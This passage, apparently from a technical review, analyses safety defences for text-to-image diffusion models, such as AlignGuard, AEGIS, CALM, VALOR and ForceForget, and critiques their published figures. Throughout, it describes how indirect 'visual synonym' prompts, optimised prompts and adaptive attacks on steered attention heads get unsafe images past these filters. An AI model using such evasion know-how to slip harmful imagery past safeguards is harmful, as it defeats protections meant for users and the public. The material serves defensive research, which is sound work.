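A judge also needs background knowledge, because someone who doesn't know that a religion forbids a food will see only a meal. Saha and colleagues chose pictures that need little outside knowledge, whereas Facebook's collection of hateful memes often requires knowledge of history or popular culture. GPT-5.5 scored 72 on the memes, nine points lower than on Saha and colleagues' pictures, although the two collections differ in other ways. Associations also change, so a judge with outdated knowledge can miss a new insult even if the rule covers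 it.

Finally, the judge has to distinguish an attack from a news illustration, a history lesson or satire that uses the same elements. Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* reports that a strict written instruction stopped every misleading image researchers tried to make of public figures with extremist symbols or gestures, but also blocked ordinary political requests.

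## Widening the target and the cost to harmless images

When a list of unsafe concepts misses something, the defender can add more concepts, train on the kind of prompt that got through, or look for a single direction that represents everything unsafe. If the fourth premise of Huang and colleagues' argument is right, each of these will damage harmless images. The published results support this much better for some defences than for others.

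### Training on 723 concepts

In *AlignGuard*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion against 723 harmful concepts, using the list the Latent Guard team had compiled for its filter. A language model wrote matched unsafe and safe prompts, as had been done for Latent Guard, and Stable Diffusion then generated an image from each. This produced 23,690 pairs, 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing.

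The training method is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which developers first used to teach language models which of two answers people prefer. Here the preferred picture is always the safe one, $x^S$, and the other is the unsafe one, $x^U$. For a prompt $p$, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\Bigl(-\beta\bigl[\ell_\theta(x^S,p)-\ell_0(x^S,p)-\ell_\theta(x^U,p)+\ell_0(x^U,p)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

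where $\ell_\theta$ is the edited model's error in predicting the noise added to a picture, $\ell_0$ is the original model's error, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. Suppose the error on the safe picture falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and the error on the unsafe picture rises from 0.20 to 0.28. The bracket is then −0.13, and with $\beta=10$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.24.

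The team applies this formula to both prompts in each pair. The model learns to draw the safe picture when given the unsafe prompt, and to keep drawing what the user asked for when given the safe one. When the team left out training on the safe prompts, the CLIP score on everyday captions was 30.8 instead of 32.3.

A knife is harmless in a kitchen but not in a scene of harassment, and the team suspected that a single set of weights would not learn such distinctions well for every kind of harm, so they trained a separate adapter, a small add-on to the model, for each of seven categories. To merge the adapters, they ran 100 unsafe prompts through each one and counted how often each adapter produced the strongest response in each neuron. The merged adapter takes each neuron's weights from the adapter with the highest count for that neuron.

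The next table shows the share of pictures that Q16 and NudeNet flagged, and its last two columns show quality scores on everyday captions. "Own test set" means the 8,000 pairs held back from training. Unsafe Diffusion is a collection of prompts written by people.

| Method | Own test set | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 51% | 36% | 52% | 69.8 | 33.5 |
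| SLD | 27% | 19% | 30% | 71.5 | 32.2 |
| ESD | 22% | 25% | 21% | 73.0 | 29.6 |
| UCE | 33% | 30% | 38% | 72.0 | 32.0 |
| AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 16% | 71.0 | 32.3 |

The detectors flagged 6% of pictures made from everyday captions, so AlignGuard's 7% is about the lowest rate this test can give. On the prompts that people wrote, AlignGuard removed 69% of flagged pictures in both collections. Ordinary image quality fell slightly for this model and more for SDXL, a newer version of Stable Diffusion, where FID worsened from 68.9 to 75.2.

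The comparison is uneven because AlignGuard had all 723 concepts, along with thousands of prompts and pictures, while the other three methods had only the seven category names. Those three collapsed when the team gave them the full list, so the table reports their results with the shorter one. The results can't separate the benefit of a longer list from the benefit of a different training method, but they do show that a long list doesn't have to ruin ordinary pictures the way UCE's list of 500 artists did.

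### Harms outside the training list

AlignGuard's training used all 723 concepts, so there is no direct test on an unseen concept. In the closest test, Liu and colleagues scored each of the seven adapters, before merging, on all seven categories.

The adapters did almost as well on categories they had not been trained on. Averaged over the table, the share of flagged pictures fell from 51% to 16% in an adapter's own category and to 19% in the other six. For sexual prompts, the hate adapter cut the share from 54% to 11%, while the sexual content adapter cut it to 16%.

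This is some of the strongest evidence that training on one harm can carry over to another. Liu and colleagues suggest that the categories share visual features, such as blood in scenes of both violence and self-harm. A less encouraging explanation is that one language model wrote all the unsafe prompts, and if they share a tone or vocabulary, any adapter could learn to react to that. An adapter might also make every picture tamer, and the table has no quality scores to check for this.

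The evidence that a longer list works better is weak. A single adapter trained on all seven categories averaged about 20% across them (the paper prints 16%, which doesn't match the seven scores). Adapters trained on only one category averaged 18%. The average fell to 7% only after merging, so how the team organised the training seems to matter more than the number of harms it covered.

Using more examples also gave uneven results:

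| Share of training data used | Flagged pictures | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27.3 |
| 25% | 16% | 27.3 |
| 50% | 17% | 27.2 |
| 100% | 7% | 32.3 |

Liu and colleagues describe this as the expected loss from having less data, but the model trained on a tenth of the data was safer than the one trained on half. The CLIP score barely changes across the first three rows and then jumps by five points, so something besides the amount of data may have differed between the runs.

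### Showing rival defences visual synonyms

Huang and colleagues tried the more direct remedy of retraining three rival defences on visual synonyms. These are the results for nudity on the test set of 89 visual synonyms, with quality again measured on everyday captions:

| Defence | Flagged, before and after | CLIP score, before and after | FID, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 79.78% to 0% | 30.58 to 29.56 | 69.41 to 70.45 |
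| AdvUnlearn | 17% to 0% | 28.80 to 29.59 | 77.37 to 70.24 |
| ConceptPrune | 11.24% to 6.74% | 30.63 to 29.85 | 72.25 to 82.87 |
| AEGIS | 3.37% | 30.21 | 68.99 |

ConceptPrune's FID rose by more than ten points, while the number of flagged pictures fell only from ten to six. ESD lost about one point on each quality measure, and AdvUnlearn improved on both. Huang and colleagues conclude that the gains "come at a clear utility cost", which is true of ConceptPrune but the opposite of what happened with AdvUnlearn.

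ESD went from 71 flagged pictures to none, so its design allows it to cover visual synonyms, but it had not previously been trained on any. This supports the claim that exposure matters, but undermines the description of the weakness as a "fundamental structural blind spot", because an operator could apparently fix it with more training data.

The retrained versions are also the fairer comparison for AEGIS, because its developers used 60 visual synonyms per concept to choose where it intervenes. Two of the three retrained versions did at least as well as AEGIS on this test. The difference between zero flagged pictures and the three from AEGIS may be due to chance, since zero out of 89 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%.

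For violence, retraining cut ESD's rate from 29.75% to 0%. AdvUnlearn's published rate fell from 23% to 6.74%, but the 6.74% is probably a copying mistake. The same figure and the same two quality scores appear in ConceptPrune's results for nudity. Also, 6.74% matches 6 pictures out of 89, but no whole number out of the 121 violence prompts gives that percentage.

The success may not extend to every visual synonym. A single language model wrote the test prompts, and if the retraining prompts came from the same procedure, the retrained defences may have learned patterns specific to that procedure. Human-written synonyms might be harder to block. The team also tested the retrained defences only on visual synonyms, so the results don't show whether these defences still block optimised prompts.

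### What happens to harmless lookalikes

Everyday captions are a poor test of the damage this retraining is most likely to do, because few of them ask for anything that looks like blood or nudity. If ESD trains a model on a prompt for spilled red paint as an example of blood, the model learns to avoid generating paint, even when that is all the user wants.

Huang and colleagues show sample pictures in which the retrained defences distort harmless lookalikes, but they give scores only for the original versions. They used five prompts for each concept, including a chef chopping tomatoes for violence and a shop mannequin in beige shapewear for nudity. This table sets the CLIP scores on those prompts beside the share of flagged pictures that each defence removed on visual synonyms:

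| Defence | Nudity removed | CLIP score, nudity lookalikes | Violence removed | CLIP score, violence lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.1 | – | 33.3 |
| Safe-CLIP | 50% | 33.1 | 92% | 32.4 |
| SAFREE | 55% | 32.6 | 88% | 30.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 83% | 31.1 | – | – |
| UCE | 69% | 33.4 | 77% | 31.8 |
| Receler | 80% | 31.4 | 74% | 31.9 |
| SLD, strong setting | 44% | 32.9 | 92% | 30.7 |
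| SafeGen | 76% | 34.0 | – | – |
| ConceptPrune | 89% | 32.6 | – | – |
| CAD | 88% | 30.7 | 82% | 31.9 |
| AEGIS | 97% | 35.3 | 100% | 34.8 |

For nudity, the defences that block more visual synonyms tend to score slightly lower on the lookalikes. The six earlier defences that let through the fewest synonyms average 32.2 on the lookalikes, and the other ten average 32.9. But defences that block about the same amount can differ widely in how much they lower the lookalike score. ConceptPrune and CAD both removed nearly 90% of the nudity, yet ConceptPrune lost half a point on the lookalikes and CAD lost more than two. Safe-CLIP and SLD both removed 92% of the violence, but Safe-CLIP lost about 0.8 points and SLD about 2.5.

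AEGIS has the best scores, but they are hard to interpret because they are two points higher than the unprotected model's, and a defence that left lookalikes alone would only match that model. Steering away from nudity might make a mannequin look more like a mannequin, which would raise the score. The difference could also be due to chance, because with five prompts a ten-point change in one picture moves the average by two points.

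### One direction for everything unsafe

A defender might try to find what all unsafe concepts have in common and remove that, rather than adding to a list. SAFREE, which projects prompts away from a subspace of forbidden phrases, relies on a similar assumption. But when Park and colleagues built such a subspace from six of seven unsafe categories in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, the subspace covered the seventh far less well than the other six.

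An invented example shows why adding categories can damage harmless images. Each term is a vector whose first coordinate stands for violence, the second for hate and the third for everything else. Coverage is the share of a term's squared length that lies inside the subspace.

| Term | Embedding | Covered by violence alone | Covered by violence and hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabbing | (1, 0, 0) | 100% | 100% |
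| Racist symbol | (0, 1, 0) | 0% | 100% |
| Surgery | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 36% | 36% |
| Protest march | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0% | 36% |

The narrow subspace misses the racist symbol. The wider one catches it, but projection now also removes part of "protest march".

This would matter less if unsafe terms lay along a few directions. Park and colleagues measured how spread out they are with the effective rank,

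$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Bigr)$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the terms' total variation along direction $j$. If two directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 2, and if the shares are 90% and 10%, it is about 1.4. A single category of 30 terms came to around 22, and all 210 terms together came to 187.47.

Those two figures are inconsistent. Under the published formula, the value for all the terms can't exceed about 160, which is the sum of the seven category values plus six for the differences between the category averages. One figure may come from a slightly different formula. Even 160 would be far too many for a compact subspace, but the team gives no figure for 210 assorted harmless terms, so it's unclear whether unsafe terms are unusually scattered or just as varied as any long list of words.

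The choice of terms also affects the result. When the team built two subspaces, each from a separate sample of ten terms in the same unsafe category, their overlap averaged 0.56, where 1 means identical. With five terms it was 0.34. Harmless categories were only slightly more consistent, at 0.62 and 0.37. Two operators who each wrote ten words for "violence" could therefore remove rather different things.

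Park and colleagues then looked at the harmless terms most at risk of being mistaken for unsafe ones. They trained a linear classifier to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones like "mountain" and "apple". It caught 94.5% of unsafe terms it had not seen in training and wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary terms. It wrongly flagged 27.0% of harmless terms from combat sports, military history, action films, emergency medicine, and hunting and butchery, about eight times the rate for ordinary terms.

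Some of these errors are unavoidable for a classifier that sees only a word or short phrase. "Bleeding" is on the unsafe list under self-harm and on the harmless list under emergency medicine, and "skinning" is also on both. A full prompt would usually make the meaning clearer. The harmless terms in the training data were also all easy to tell apart from the unsafe ones, so training did little to teach the classifier the difference between surgery and stabbing. Latent Guard did much worse on synonyms when its developers trained it without harmless near-copies, so adding medical and sporting terms to the training data might reduce the 27% considerably.

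Removing the subspace damaged the harmless terms. The team compared each term's ten nearest neighbours before and after projection. Unsafe terms changed most, followed by harmless terms near the boundary and then by ordinary terms. Removing more directions worsened the damage near the boundary and began to affect ordinary terms. The order was the same in two other text encoders, including one that SDXL uses. For defences that project text embeddings, this is good evidence for the fourth premise.

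All these measurements are of text embeddings. A small test on images in the same paper gave more encouraging results. It covered 20 categories of harm, with ten pictures per category for each method and a vision-language model as the judge. SLD cut the share of unsafe pictures from 32% to 18%, and SAFREE cut it to 20.5%, though both are built around the seven categories. The 20 categories overlap with those seven, since both sets include sexual content, so the test does not isolate unlisted harms. But together with the results for AlignGuard's adapters, these results fit the idea that different harms have more in common inside the image network than in the text encoder.

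### Damage from a narrow target

A defence can damage harmless images even when its target is narrow. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tests six editing methods on 79 everyday objects, described with and without a size, colour and material, such as "a small red wooden car". The researchers erased one concept at a time and used CLIP to check which concepts still appeared in the pictures.

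| Method | Erased concept still recognised | Other concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 92% |
| UCE | 30% | 67% |
| RECE | 23% | 58% |
| MACE | 29% | 55% |
| SPM | 34% | 53% |
| ESD | 33% | 54% |
| AdvUnlearn | 25% | 55% |

Every method lost at least 25 percentage points on concepts it should have kept, with the largest losses on concepts close to the erased one. In one example, a model edited to erase "red car" drew a white bus when prompted for a red bus.

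Usual quality scores may hide much of this damage because the everyday captions they use rarely specify details such as the colour of a bus. In Huang and colleagues' tests, ESD's CLIP score on such captions was only 0.3 points below the unprotected model's. They had erased nudity rather than an object, so the two results describe different edits.

The edits also made the models worse at matching descriptions to the right objects. After one model lost the ability to draw couches, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant produced two blue plants. This kind of error increased by 17 to 26% across the methods, compared with the unedited model.

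The same edits were also too narrow. When the researchers erased a broad class such as "vehicle", particular kinds such as cars still appeared in more than 80% of cases across six classes. An edit can therefore remove things the defender wanted to keep and still leave much of its intended target. None of the erased concepts was unsafe, so the results might differ for nudity or violence.

The table also gives little evidence of a fixed trade-off between safety and damage to other concepts. SPM removed the least of its target and did the most harm to other concepts, while AdvUnlearn removed more of its target than ESD did and preserved slightly more of everything else. Erasing the kinds within a class one after another removed the class more effectively than erasing them all at once, so a defender with a long list of indirect descriptions might do better to add them gradually.

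## Detecting unsafe meaning while the image forms

A defender can look for unsafe content in the half-formed picture instead of adding more indirect descriptions to a list. Chen and colleagues did this in *EIUP* by matching the word "nude" against the forming image. They first considered weakening words in the user's own prompt. In one example, the word whose attention map best matched the naked region was "on". Weakening it changed the girl's whole figure, while weakening "girl" changed only her face. Their method therefore adds the attention map for "nude" to those of the user's prompt and gives it a negative weight, so the defender still has to supply the word.

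AEGIS, the defence of Huang and colleagues, makes a similar comparison inside individual attention heads.

### How AEGIS finds the heads

AEGIS starts from an anchor, which is "A photo of a nude person" for nudity and "A photo of a bloody violent scene" for violence. The program generates one picture from the anchor and another from the prompt $c$ under study. At each layer $l$ and denoising step $t$, it compares the activations $h_l$ of the two runs:

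$$S_{l,t}(c)=\cos\bigl(h_l(z_t^{c},t,c),\;h_l(z_t^{\text{anc}},t,c_{\text{anc}})\bigr)$$

Huang and colleagues plotted this similarity on a scale where harmless prompts are 0 and I2P prompts are 1. Visual synonyms stay close to the harmless prompts in the early steps, then move towards the I2P prompts as the picture takes shape. This fits the argument that different prompts for similar pictures end up using the same parts of the denoiser. But the scale doesn't show how big the gap between 0 and 1 is, and I2P is an odd reference for violence because the violence classifier flagged few of the pictures generated from its prompts.

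The next step is to find which parts of the network best distinguish unsafe prompts from harmless ones. For each concept, the team used 60 visual synonyms, labelled $y=1$, and 60 harmless prompts, labelled $y=0$. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the label from the similarities, with a penalty on the size of its weights $\eta$:

$$\min_{\eta_0,\eta}\;-\sum_i\bigl[y_i\log\hat y_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-\hat y_i)\bigr]+\lambda\sum_{l,t}|\eta_{l,t}|$$

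Here $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability that prompt $i$ is unsafe. The Lasso penalty pushes most weights to zero. The first round selects the most informative 5% of layers, and the second scores the attention heads inside them. About 10% of the heads account for nearly 70% of the total weight, and AEGIS acts only on these heads.

The concentration is partly a product of the method, because a Lasso is designed to give a short list. When two heads carry the same information, it may keep either one. The list might also change with other prompts, since the Lasso fits a separate weight for every head at every step using only 120 prompts.

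A separate check gives better evidence that the chosen heads matter. For each of the top five heads, the team took the 20 generations closest to the anchor, 100 in all, and did the same for five random heads. In a mixture of visual synonyms and harmless prompts, 96 of the top heads' 100 generations were unsafe for violence and all 100 for nudity, compared with 19 and 9 for the random heads. In a mixture of I2P and harmless prompts, all 100 of the top heads' generations were unsafe for both concepts, compared with 56 and 63 for the random heads. If that mixture contained all 300 I2P prompts and all 200 harmless ones, chance would give about 60. The I2P result is more informative because the team had chosen the heads using visual synonyms.

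### How AEGIS steers them

During generation, AEGIS changes the output $\mathbf v$ of each chosen head at every step. Let $\mathbf a$ be the same head's output for the anchor and $\hat{\mathbf a}$ a vector of length one in that direction. The new output is

$$\mathbf v^{\text{new}}=\mathbf v-\alpha\,\omega\,\lVert\mathbf v\rVert\,\hat{\mathbf a},\qquad \omega=\min\Bigl(1,\max\bigl(0,\tfrac{\cos(\mathbf v,\mathbf a)}{\beta}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

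The parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly AEGIS intervenes. The gate $\omega$ is 0 when the output has no similarity to the anchor and rises to 1 when the similarity reaches the threshold $\beta$.

Suppose a head's output has length 10 and a similarity of 0.3 to the anchor, so its component along the anchor is 3. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. With a strength of 1, AEGIS subtracts 1 × 0.6 × 10 = 6 from that component, which changes it from 3 to −3. The head now pushes the picture away from the anchor as strongly as it had pushed towards it.

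If the strength were 0.5, the same as the threshold, AEGIS would subtract 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3 and leave a component of 0. This holds for any positive similarity below the threshold, because the new component is

$$\lVert\mathbf v\rVert\cos(\mathbf v,\mathbf a)\Bigl(1-\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\Bigr)$$

When $\alpha=\beta$, AEGIS only removes the unsafe component, much as SAFREE's projection removes it from a prompt's embedding. Huang and colleagues argue that removal is too weak because other parts of the network can still bring the unsafe content back.

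AEGIS's actual settings are far more forceful than those in the example. The threshold is 0.01 for both concepts, and the strength is 6.0 for nudity and 4.5 for violence. With the nudity settings, the gate in the example is fully open, AEGIS subtracts 60, and the component goes from 3 to −57. The head's output becomes nearly six times as long and points almost directly away from the anchor.

In practice, the AEGIS gate is close to an on-off switch. The paper describes it as making subtle corrections to borderline pictures, but it does so only for similarities between 0 and 0.01. Above that, AEGIS steers at full strength. The choice of heads must therefore provide most of the protection for harmless pictures, which would also explain why the same steering ruined pictures when the team applied it to random heads.

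### Results on three models

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, AEGIS hardly changes the quality scores for everyday captions. The table shows the attack success rate on visual synonyms before and after adding AEGIS.

| Model | Nudity | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.98 to 0.03 | 0.65 to 0.00 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.54 to 0.02 | 0.51 to 0.04 |
| FLUX.1 | 85.4% to 39.7% | 57.9% to 26.3% |

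The 0.00 for violence means that none of the 121 pictures were flagged, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The training and test synonyms don't overlap, but the same procedure produced both. AEGIS also did well on kinds of prompts that weren't used to choose the heads. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the nudity rates were 2% on I2P, 1% on MMA-Diffusion and 9% on Ring-A-Bell.

On FLUX.1, AEGIS removed only a little over half of the flagged pictures for visual synonyms, even though the team searched for new heads in that model. It still did better than the four other defences they tried, the best of which left 67% for nudity and 43% for violence. The exact FLUX.1 figures are doubtful, because 39.7% doesn't match a whole number of pictures out of 67 or 89 prompts, and 26.3% doesn't match one out of 121.

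Huang and colleagues don't explain the gap between the models. One possible reason is that the prompt also reaches FLUX.1 through the pooled embedding, which steering heads doesn't block. Another is that the settings were too weak for the new model. Image quality on FLUX.1 hardly changed, which suggests that there was room for stronger steering.

AEGIS adds less than a second to the time it takes to generate an image. On the same graphics card, generating an image took 3.11 seconds without a defence, 3.99 with AEGIS, 4.39 with SLD, 4.43 with SAFREE and 11.60 with SAeUron.

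The team also tested AEGIS against an attacker who knows which heads it steers. A program searched for changes to prompts that made those heads respond less while keeping each prompt's embedding close to the original. The heads did respond less, but the attack success rate stayed near zero. However, the search didn't reward unsafe pictures, so it may have reduced the heads' response by making the prompts harmless. Searching for prompts that make the defended model produce unsafe pictures is a harder test, as ConceptPrune's results showed. No other team is known to have repeated the AEGIS test.

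### Correcting only where the prompt calls for it

Park and colleagues propose a defence called CALM as an alternative to a single unsafe subspace. It uses a bank of phrase pairs, each with one unsafe phrase and one harmless one. A language model wrote 30 pairs for each of seven categories, such as "riot" and "protest" for violence.

CALM first decides which categories apply to a prompt. For each pair $i$, with embeddings $u_i$ for the unsafe phrase and $b_i$ for the harmless one, it computes a margin from the prompt's embedding $x$. It then combines the margins of a category's $n$ pairs into a score:

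$$m_i=\cos(x,u_i)-\cos(x,b_i),\qquad s_c=\gamma\log\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i e^{m_i/\gamma}\Bigr)$$

If a prompt for a protest march had a similarity of 0.50 to "riot" and 0.62 to "protest", its margin on that pair would be 0.50 − 0.62 = −0.12. CALM acts on at most three categories with positive scores, and if no category has a positive score, it does not alter the image.

A single match may not be enough to trigger CALM. Park and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.1. At that setting, if a prompt has a margin of 0.2 on one pair and −0.05 on the other 29, the category's score is about −0.02, so CALM does nothing.

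For each category that applies, CALM takes the average difference between the unsafe and harmless phrases as a direction $q$, with length one. It corrects a token's embedding $h$ only if the token lies on the unsafe side or within a small margin of the boundary. When one category applies, the correction is

$$h^{*}=h-\bigl(q^\top h+0.05\,\lVert h\rVert\bigr)\,q$$

A token of length 10 with a component of 3 along $q$ ends up at −0.5, just over the boundary. With its real settings, AEGIS would move a head's output from 3 to −57.

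How the phrases are paired matters less to this step than the paper implies. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so shuffling the harmless phrases within a category would leave $q$ unchanged. The published lists seem misaligned in the sexual category, where "breasts" is paired with "singing" and "genitals" with "upper body". The pairing does affect the margins that decide whether a category applies.

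CALM also corrects the image during the first 30% of denoising steps. It compares the noise predictions for a category's unsafe and harmless phrases, then subtracts the part of the prompt's effect that points in the unsafe direction. In a test on 30 prompts, the attack success rate was 6.7% with both corrections, 10.0% without the image correction and 28.9% without the text correction. CALM therefore depends mainly on the text correction.

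CALM is probably weak against visual synonyms, though Park and colleagues report no test of this. Its bank pairs "bloodbath" with "red backdrop" and "bloodshed" with "red color". A prompt for spilled red paint is probably closer to the harmless phrase in both pairs, so CALM would tend to leave it alone. That is right when someone wants a picture of paint, but it would also let someone pass the paint off as blood. The image correction wouldn't help, because CALM applies it only to categories that the prompt has already triggered.

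CALM does much better on optimised prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut the attack success rate for nudity on MMA-Diffusion from 96% to 18%, compared with 41% for the next best defence in the comparison. FID hardly changed. The next table gives the rates on Ring-A-Bell for several models.

| Model | Unprotected | SAFREE | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 80% | 28% | 8% |
| SDXL | 70% | 30% | 24% |
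| FLUX.1 | 73% | 72% | 43% |
| SANA1.5 | 39% | 28% | 17% |
| OmniGen2 | 62% | 33% | 19% |

FLUX.1 is again the hardest model to protect. CALM removed 41% of the flagged pictures on it, and AEGIS removed 45% on its own version of the same test. The two defences act in different places, so the difficulty probably comes more from the model than from either method.

The exact wording of the bank seems to matter little. When Park and colleagues kept only a quarter of the pairs, the success rate on 30 prompts was 8.9%, compared with 10.0% for the full bank. Banks written by two other language models worked about as well.

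CALM also generalised somewhat beyond its seven categories. In the team's test on 20 categories that partly overlap with those seven, 11.5% of its pictures were unsafe, compared with 18% for SLD, which uses the same seven, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

### Rewriting the prompt and checking the picture

Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, put a language model in front of the image generator. Their system, VALOR, checks each prompt for forbidden words and compares the prompt's embedding with a list of unsafe phrases. It also analyses the grammar to find prompts like "naked running is forbidden", since an image model tends to draw the naked running and ignore the prohibition.

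Another check deals with combined harm. VALOR keeps one list of sensitive places, such as a congress, and one of acts that would be inappropriate there, such as pole dancing. It flags a prompt only if the prompt is close to an entry on both lists:

$$\max_{\ell\in L}\cos\bigl(f(p),f(\ell)\bigr)>\tau\quad\text{and}\quad\max_{a\in A}\cos\bigl(f(p),f(a)\bigr)>\tau$$

Here $f$ is a sentence encoder, $L$ and $A$ are the two lists, and $\tau$ is a threshold. Unlike a sum of risk scores, this rule can allow a place and an act separately but block them together. However, it blocks every listed place paired with any listed act. In the example of two religions that forbid different foods, it would block all four pairings unless the operator kept separate lists for each religion.

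When a check flags a prompt, the language model rewrites it following instructions that list what to remove and what to keep. An image checker then examines the picture. If the picture fails, VALOR adds words to the prompt to steer the picture towards a harmless illustration style, then generates it again.

On sexual prompts from I2P, the share of safe pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 rose from 68% to 93%, about the same as with RECE. On prompts from 4chan, it rose from 83% to 99.6%. On 412 prompts that the team wrote to test social norms, VALOR with one language model missed 11% of the unsafe ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. The team also wrote the lists, which may therefore fit these prompts better than real requests.

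The image checker offers weak protection against combined harm. About 63% of the 412 prompts were unsafe, yet the checker passed 85% of the pictures that unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from them. Some of those pictures may have left out the offending act, but the checker probably missed it in others.

An ablation suggests that the written instructions do more for safety than the lists. When Zhao and colleagues skipped the checks and had the language model rewrite every prompt, 97.3% of pictures were safe, compared with 96.8% for the full system. The false-positive rate rose to 100% because the system also rewrote every harmless prompt. The lists are useful mainly because they keep harmless prompts from being reworded. The instructions ban words like "zombie" outright, which would spoil a request for a zombie film poster.

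The order of these steps is a problem for visual synonyms, because the language model receives a prompt only after one of the earlier checks has flagged it. A request for spilled red paint would probably pass all of those checks, leaving the image checker as the only safeguard. An operator could instead run the language model on every prompt, adding 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt in the team's tests.

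### Rewarding the model for safe pictures

Han and Li (2026), in *ForceForget*, return to editing the model but let an image classifier define what to remove. The model generates pictures from four prompts: "nudity", "sexual", "naked" and "erotic". The classifier gives each picture a score for "neutral" and one for "porn", and the safety reward is

$$r_{\text{safe}}=\text{neutral}-2\times\text{porn}$$

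A picture with scores of 0.1 and 0.8 receives a reward of −1.5, while one with scores of 0.9 and 0.05 receives 0.8. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to make pictures with higher rewards more likely.

With this reward alone, the model could learn to answer every prompt with an empty landscape. Han and Li therefore add a second reward for keeping the harmless content. A captioning program describes each picture, and a filter deletes sexual words from the description, so "a nude woman with blond hair" becomes "a woman with blond hair". CLIP then measures how well the picture matches the filtered description. Matching the phrase "a photo of person wearing cloth" also earns a reward.

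On I2P, the edited model reduced NudeNet's detections from 810 to 38, compared with 133 for ESD. No nudity was detected in the pictures from Ring-A-Bell or MMA-Diffusion. However, the MMA-Diffusion test seems to have been easy, since 96% of ESD's pictures in the same comparison were also free of detected nudity, whereas Huang and colleagues measured 42% for ESD. The edit also made everyday pictures somewhat worse, raising FID from 19.6 to 26.7.

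A classifier can flag an unsafe picture whatever words produced it, so this kind of training could in principle cover visual synonyms. Han and Li used only the four explicit words, so their training never penalised the model for an unsafe picture that came from a harmless prompt. It is not known whether the change carries over to such prompts, and the same is true of ESD.

Han and Li also trained a version on "nudity" and "violence" and tested it on all seven I2P categories. The share of inappropriate pictures fell from 35% to 13% on average in the sexual and violence categories, and from 34% to 12% in the other five. The drop in the other five is weaker evidence than it looks that the defence carries over to harms not named in training, because MACE, included in the comparison as a method for removing nudity, did almost as well there, at 13%. It's hard to see how removing nudity could prevent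 hateful pictures. Both methods may simply make pictures tamer, or Han and Li's detector may respond to a general look that the categories share.

### What the operator still has to supply

The newer defences still depend on exposed concepts, but they differ in what they need from the operator.

| Defence | What the operator supplies | What a new category requires |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | For each concept, an anchor phrase, 60 visual synonyms and 60 harmless prompts | A new anchor, new examples and another search for heads |
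| CALM | 30 pairs of phrases for each category | More pairs |
| VALOR | Lists of words, phrases, places and acts, plus written instructions | New entries and a few sentences |
| ForceForget | Four words and an image classifier | A classifier that recognises the new harm, and more training |

The training needed to add a category varies a good deal. AEGIS can fit its regression in seconds, whereas ForceForget took 12 GPU hours to remove nudity. VALOR needs no training, so it is the easiest to extend once an operator notices a gap.

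AEGIS probably can't cover a new category with the heads it already uses, because Huang and colleagues found that nudity and violence activate different sets of heads. Within a category, it is unclear how much AEGIS's performance depends on using visual synonyms to choose the heads. Huang and colleagues could have checked this by choosing the heads using only prompts that name the concept and then testing the defence on visual synonyms, but they report no such experiment. ConceptPrune did well on visual synonyms without being given any beforehand, so AEGIS might have too.

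Park and colleagues could run a similar experiment on CALM by deleting the sexual phrases from its bank and repeating the nudity tests. The smaller banks they tested still contained phrases from every category, so those tests show that CALM can work with fewer phrases but not whether it can work when a whole category is missing.
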